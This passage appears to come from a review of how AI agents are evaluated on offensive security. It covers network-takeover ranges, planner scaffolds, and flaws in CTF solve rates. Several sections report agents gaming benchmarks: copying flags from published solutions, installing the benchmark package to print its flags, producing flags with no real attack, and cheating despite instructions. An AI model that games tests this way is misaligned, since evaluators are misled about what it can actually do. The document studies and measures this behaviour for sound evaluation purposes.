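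That doesn't necessarily contradict the Zero Energy result, in which the same model took over a hardened network in every completed run. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", and the two tests pose different problems. A FrontierCyber challenge targets a particular product, whose maker may have spent years removing flaws. A company network combines many products, and an attacker can look for mistakes in how they are connected. Zero Energy also had some protections switched off and gave the agents more access than its designers intended. GPT-6 Astra can apparently take over a well-designed network under favourable conditions but not defeat the best-protected individual systems.

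The Last Ones and Zero Energy have no active defenders, so neither requires a model to avoid detection. Irregular tested that skill in a separate set of challenges, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The improvement was much larger on multi-stage attacks, where the success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Sperisen and colleagues also call for tests with active defenders, because ranges made up only of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be too easy.

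### Do these results make planners unnecessary?

Attacks across several machines don't always need a planner outside the model, a question that the tests of CheckMate and PentestGPT v2 left open. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview kept a 32-step attack going in a simple loop, using its own summaries as memory, so it must have done the planning within its ordinary reasoning.

Zero Energy shows a limit of planners such as CheckMate, which depend on a fixed library of actions. During the attack, the agents invented techniques and built tools that no library could have listed in advance. A planner that writes its strategy as prose would not have this limit.

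But a simple loop can succeed without being the best design. Mythos Preview failed in seven of its first ten attempts on The Last Ones. A planner might have made the model more reliable, as one seemed to in Bouchari and colleagues' tests, or achieved the same result with fewer tokens. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so a planner could only have made it faster or cheaper.

The comparison with older planner systems is also uneven. D-CIPHER had a budget of $3 per challenge, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost 56 times as much. The models were about two years apart, and the targets were different. UK AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's in its CTF tests.

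Other tests suggest that the scaffold, or harness, still matters. Booz Allen, a US consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models on their own understates the risk, which depends on the combination of model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy. This is evidence for better scaffolds in general rather than for planning specifically, since a harness can help in many other ways.

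Irregular treats the choice of scaffold as part of the test. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports each FrontierCyber success rate from the best-performing scaffold, which suggests that results differ between scaffolds.

A controlled test would run one model on one range with and without a planner, giving both versions the same tools and total token budget. With the simple loop, the model should complete the range only some of the time, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. If a planner raised the success rate from 30% to 60%, researchers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, those 84 runs would cost about $14,000.

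## How agents got the flag and what a solve rate shows

A correct flag shows that an agent got the flag, but not that it carried out the attack the challenge's designer intended. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced 1,056 correct flags to their source and found that agents got 16.2% of them without an attack or a sound calculation. Excluding those flags lowers the overall solve rate from 76.1% to 63.8%. The lower figure may understate the agents' skill, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the challenge without it.

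### Where the flags came from

Milner and colleagues ran D-CIPHER with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges. The challenges came from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, the HackTheBox set and CTFTiny, a selection of 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Each attempt had a $3 limit. The researchers could evaluate 1,388 of the 1,435 attempts.

The auditing program, CTF-ABACUS, sorts the actions of the planner and executors by time. A language model labels each action, for example as exploring the target or exploiting a flaw, and identifies the first real attack. The program also finds where the flag first appeared. The category depends on that source and on whether an attack came before the flag appeared.

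| How the agent got the flag | Flags |
|---|---|
| From the target, after an attack | 770 |
| By working it out in its reasoning | 115 |
| From the target, without an attack | 151 |
| From memory of its training data | 9 |
| From an outside source, such as a published solution | 8 |
| By a guess, a leak in the run's own context or unclear means | 3 |

The last four rows cover the 171 unsupported flags. Most came from challenges that left the flag exposed, not from memory or published solutions.

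In one InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download a program and find its help option, but the download address no longer worked. The agent never ran the program, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In a Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it found the contest organisers' public solution, which included the flag. The intended solution was impossible in both runs, so an agent that attempted only that would have scored zero.

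### How reliable are the judges?

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged every run, so the researchers can check whether either one favours agents built on its own model family. The figures above use Claude's labels. People decided all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in an agent's reasoning.

Security researchers also judged 92 other cases without seeing the program's verdict. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the flags obtained without an attack. These percentages imply that the sample contained only 15 or 30 of the latter, so the 86.7% is a rough figure. If both rates held for the full set, people would reject about 50 of the 770 genuine solves and accept about 20 of the 151 flags obtained without an attack. The unsupported share would then be about 19% instead of 16.2%.

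A simple keyword search can't replace this work. Milner and colleagues tried one on the command that first revealed each flag, and it marked as suspicious 28% of the flags backed by an attack and 29% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be the intended solution in one challenge and a shortcut in another. GPT-4 solved a beginner's challenge as the designer intended by printing the readable text in a file, but on a harder challenge that command might reveal a flag the designer forgot to hide. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a person can't always tell the difference on very easy challenges.

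### One solve rate, three ways

The ordinary solve rate counts all 1,056 flags:

1,056 / 1,388 = 76.1%

Removing the 171 unsupported flags gives

885 / 1,388 = 63.8%

Milner and colleagues' own verified score also removes the 115 flags that agents worked out in their reasoning:

770 / 1,388 = 55.5%

The strictest figure seems too low as a measure of skill, because an agent that decodes a message without running a program has still decoded it, and people checked these cases. But the 63.8% is an average over very different benchmarks. Unsupported flags made up 8.6% of the total on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench.

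The stricter score lowered every model's result by 17 to 23 percentage points and changed the models' ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. On the HackTheBox set it was −0.06, so a model's original rank did not predict its new one. With only six models, a few flags can change the order, so some of the reordering is probably due to chance.

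### Could the agents have solved the challenges properly?

Subtracting shortcut solves from a solve rate counts each one as a failure, which *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) shows can be misleading. The researchers gave 22 models web access and ran them on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions. They excluded one run in which a Grok model took no useful actions.

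| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Challenges passed | Passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 33.0% | 210 of 506 | 132 |
| Solve the challenge legitimately | 18.6% | 204 of 483 | 174 |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 8.5% | 185 of 506 | 174 |

When the prompt didn't tell Claude Opus 4.8 to solve the challenges legitimately, it passed 19, but only eight without cheating. When the prompt did, it passed 20, all without cheating. Counting only the eight legitimate solves from the first condition would therefore have greatly understated what the model could do. Its score fell to 14 under the strictest instruction, perhaps because the model became too cautious, though each condition had only one run per challenge.

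Kouremetis and colleagues define cheating broadly, so their cheating rates include every pass in which the agent made a prohibited search, even if it also carried out a real attack. In the first condition, the agents had web tools and no rule against looking for solutions. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, reported in December 2025 that it had found only four successful lookups in its Cybench logs, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. It also found that a configuration file had accidentally exposed a flag. Agents often tried to guess Cybench flags but never succeeded.

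UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat in security tests, and that AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing capability results.

### Contamination and CTFusion

Contamination means that a model's training data included a challenge or its solution. An agent can also look up a solution during a test. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) studied both problems using older models.

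D-CIPHER was first given web search and tested on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, with three attempts at each. It began by searching for background, as human players often do. Its average solve rate over three models rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, equivalent to a rise from 68 to 130 solves out of 540.

The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63, the agent tried to copy the flag directly, and in the other eight it used a published solution. In one case, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags, and printed the one it needed. Web search added 62 solves, so copying could explain most of the gain. But search can also help legitimately, as on one binary exploitation challenge where the agent read general tutorials and then analysed the program itself.

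Contamination from training is harder to measure because it leaves no search in the logs. Lee and colleagues instructed D-CIPHER to ignore any prior knowledge of the challenges. With two models, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence of memorisation, since a model can't reliably ignore what it learned in training, and the instruction may also have reduced its use of ordinary security knowledge.

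CTFusion avoids published solutions by testing agents in contests that are still running. A server gives each agent the challenge descriptions and files. A program between the agents and the contest forwards the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later ones itself. This lets all the agents share one contest account, and appear on the scoreboard as a single team, without learning what the others have solved.

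In five contests from 2025, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER had an average solve rate of 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues found that the contests had broadly similar ratings on CTFtime, a site that tracks these events, but such ratings are weak evidence of how hard individual challenges are. Live contests also don't prevent every shortcut, since a new challenge can still leave its flag exposed.

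The tests also weaken the case for D-CIPHER's planner. D-CIPHER had earlier outperformed EnIGMA, but with the same three models in these tests, EnIGMA solved 16.3% of the NYU challenges and D-CIPHER solved 12.6%. In the live contests, EnIGMA solved 7.2% and D-CIPHER 5.3%. D-CIPHER had more technical failures, so its design may not be the only reason for its lower scores.

### Partial credit

Two agents with the same solve rate can make very different progress on the challenges they fail. Suppose each of four challenges has five checkpoints, and the last is getting the flag.

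| Challenge | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Solve rate | 25% | 25% |
| Checkpoints completed | 80% | 30% |

Agent A might solve more challenges with a little more time, while Agent B can barely start on them. But the final step may be much harder than the others, so 80% of the checkpoints may not be 80% of the work. An agent that completed four of the five checkpoints on every challenge would also score 80% without getting any flags.

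*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* uses checkpoint scoring in DeepRed, a benchmark of ten virtual machines. The checkpoints come from published solutions and include finding a password, gaining a first session and getting administrator rights. In preliminary tests, no agent got the final flag on any machine, so every agent's solve rate would have been zero.

The researchers then ran ten models three times on each machine, with up to 60 steps per run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. MiniMax-M1 came second with 22%, and the weakest model completed 5%. A price limit excluded the most expensive models, so 35% was not the best score possible at the time.

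One language model summarised each run, and another used the summary to decide which checkpoints the agent had reached, so a poor summary could leave out evidence the judge needed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.78, and the best pair of models agreed with people at 0.72. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, however, agreement was worse than chance with all four judging models.

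The CTF Competency Index instead rates how an agent worked. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare each run with a human expert's solution. It rated six things: understanding of the flaw, exploration, method of attack, technical accuracy, efficiency and ability to adapt. The index is a weighted average, and all six ratings have equal weight:

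index = (sum of the six ratings) / 6

On CTFTiny, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of 50 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Pro scored higher on the index. Shao and colleagues conclude that Pro worked more systematically. But the index partly measures how closely an agent's solution resembles one person's, so an agent could lose points for a different route that works just as well. Flash's eight extra solves seem more useful than the index scores for predicting which agent will get into a system.

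The ratings may be more useful for finding out why agents fail. Successful and failed runs had similar ratings for exploration and understanding of the flaw, but failed runs were rated much lower for method, efficiency and adaptability. This doesn't fit well with Bouchari and colleagues' conclusion that agents mainly struggle to recognise flaws, though the studies used different challenges and models.

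### Wrong failures in desktop tests

Shortcuts make agents look more skilled than they are, but a faulty scoring program can make them look less skilled. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The tasks were ordinary desktop and web work, not security.

Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were wrongly counted against the agent. In 16 of these, the agent had completed the task but the marking program rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task asked the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. Another five runs were too unclear to judge.

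If an agent's recorded success rate is 60%, but 10.7% of its recorded failures were actually successes, as in this sample, its true rate would be about 64%. The error could be larger or smaller on a particular benchmark. Dong and colleagues found no wrongly recorded failures among 24 runs on WorkArena, which tests office tasks, but five among 23 on WebArena, which tests website tasks. They checked only recorded failures, so they can't say how many recorded successes were wrong.

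Two language models judged all the runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those difficult cases, the share of failures that each judge considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13.

The largest group among the 122 genuine failures was 36 runs in which the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed the same. The judges attributed 43 failures to planning and only 17 to errors in carrying out actions, such as clicking in the wrong place. This somewhat supports Ren and colleagues' view that reading the screen was not the main problem in HackWorld, but the two judge models often disagreed about causes, with a kappa of only 0.41.

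### Speed or number of solves

A ranking depends on what is counted, even when every flag is genuine. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, published in August 2026 by Hack The Box, the company behind the HackTheBox challenges, compares teams that used AI agents with human-only teams. The data come from a 72-hour contest in November 2025, so they don't reflect the newest models. People supervised the agents, so the results also don't show how the agents would have done alone.

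| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Best human-only team | 36 of 36 challenges |
| Best AI-assisted team | 32 of 36 challenges |
| Solve rate, all teams | 3.2 times as high with AI |
| Solve rate, top 5% of each group | 1.69 times as high with AI |
| Speed, top 5% of each group | 3 to 4 times as fast with AI |

The best human-only team solved more challenges than any AI-assisted team, but the strongest AI-assisted teams were faster. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* counts 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one challenge, so the human-only group had more chances to include one exceptional team. The top 5% of each group would be about 48 human-only teams and six AI-assisted teams.

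The 3.2 ratio also depends on how it was calculated. Hack The Box divided the AI-assisted teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate on each challenge, then averaged the ratios. If 4% of AI-assisted teams and 0.5% of human-only teams solved a hard challenge, it would contribute a ratio of 8, even though few teams in either group solved it. Among teams with at least one solve, AI-assisted teams had an average solve rate of 27% and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of only 1.7. The speed figures leave out teams that never solved a challenge, so they measure how quickly successful teams worked but not how often a team would succeed.

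By 2026, it was harder to separate human teams from AI teams. In Hack The Box's contest for company teams that year, 17 of the top 25 had a registered agent account. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that the teams using agents were often those that least needed help, so their high ranks don't show that the agents caused their success.

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a related dispute among players. Some care about the result and see directing an AI as a skill. Others think the point of a contest is to learn by struggling with the problem, so they don't accept a flag that a model found.
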